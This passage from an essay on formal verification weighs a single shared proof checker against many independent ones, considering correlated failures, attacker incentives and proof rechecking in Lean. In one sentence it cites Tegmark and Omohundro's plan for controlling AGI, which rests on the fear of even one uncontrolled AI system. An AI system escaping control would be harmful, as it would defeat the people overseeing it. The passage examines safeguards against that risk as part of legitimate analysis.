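| 1,000 independent checkers | 1% | 10 | 99.996% | Practically zero |
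| One shared checker | 1% | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| One shared checker with more scrutiny | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Sharing a checker doesn't change the average number of unsafe gates unless it also brings more scrutiny, but it does change how the failures are spread. With separate checkers, about ten companies have an unsafe gate, and an insurer could cover their losses. With one shared checker, usually no company has an unsafe gate, but there is a small chance that every company is exposed in the same week, which could bankrupt the insurer.

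So sharing a premise is harmful when simultaneous failures are much worse than scattered ones, as with payments, but it helps when a single failure would be about as bad as a thousand. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for controlling artificial general intelligence is closer to the second case, because they fear what even one uncontrolled system could do. For them, 1,000 separate checkers would be the worst choice in the table, since at least one would almost certainly be faulty.

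The table leaves out the attacker's incentives. A fault that opens 1,000 gates is worth far more to an attacker than a fault that opens one, so more people will look for it, and some will keep it secret. This matters most for premises whose failure is hard to notice, such as the security of a signature scheme, and less for a proof checker, as long as the companies keep their proofs and recheck them after each repair.

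The companies can also run every proof through several shared checkers, and 1,000 users still scrutinize each checker. Nobody can do the same for a specification, because only its own company knows what it should require.

### Records that would settle the matter

DeMillo and Lipton's argument implies that repairing a checker or a library should eventually invalidate a large share of the proofs built on it. If the reply is right, repairs will invalidate almost no proofs except a few built to exploit the fault. The maintainers of Lean and its main library could test this by rechecking every stored proof after each soundness repair and publishing how many fail.

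Comparing how long faults survive in shared and private parts would also help. The wrong constant in Cryspen's specification lasted 18 months, from August 2024 to February 2026, in a file that few outsiders had reason to read. If faults in widely shared parts last just as long, sharing brings less scrutiny than its defenders suppose. The comparison should account for how hard people searched, because a part that nobody attacks can look free of faults for years.

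Neither record would show whether verified systems cause less harm than tested ones. That would take a long comparison of the two, in which someone traces every loss in the verified group to the premise that failed. If most of those losses came from faulty specifications and overlooked routes, more scrutiny of proof checkers would prevent few of them. If most came from one shared checker or library, the companies would have reason to pay for a second one.
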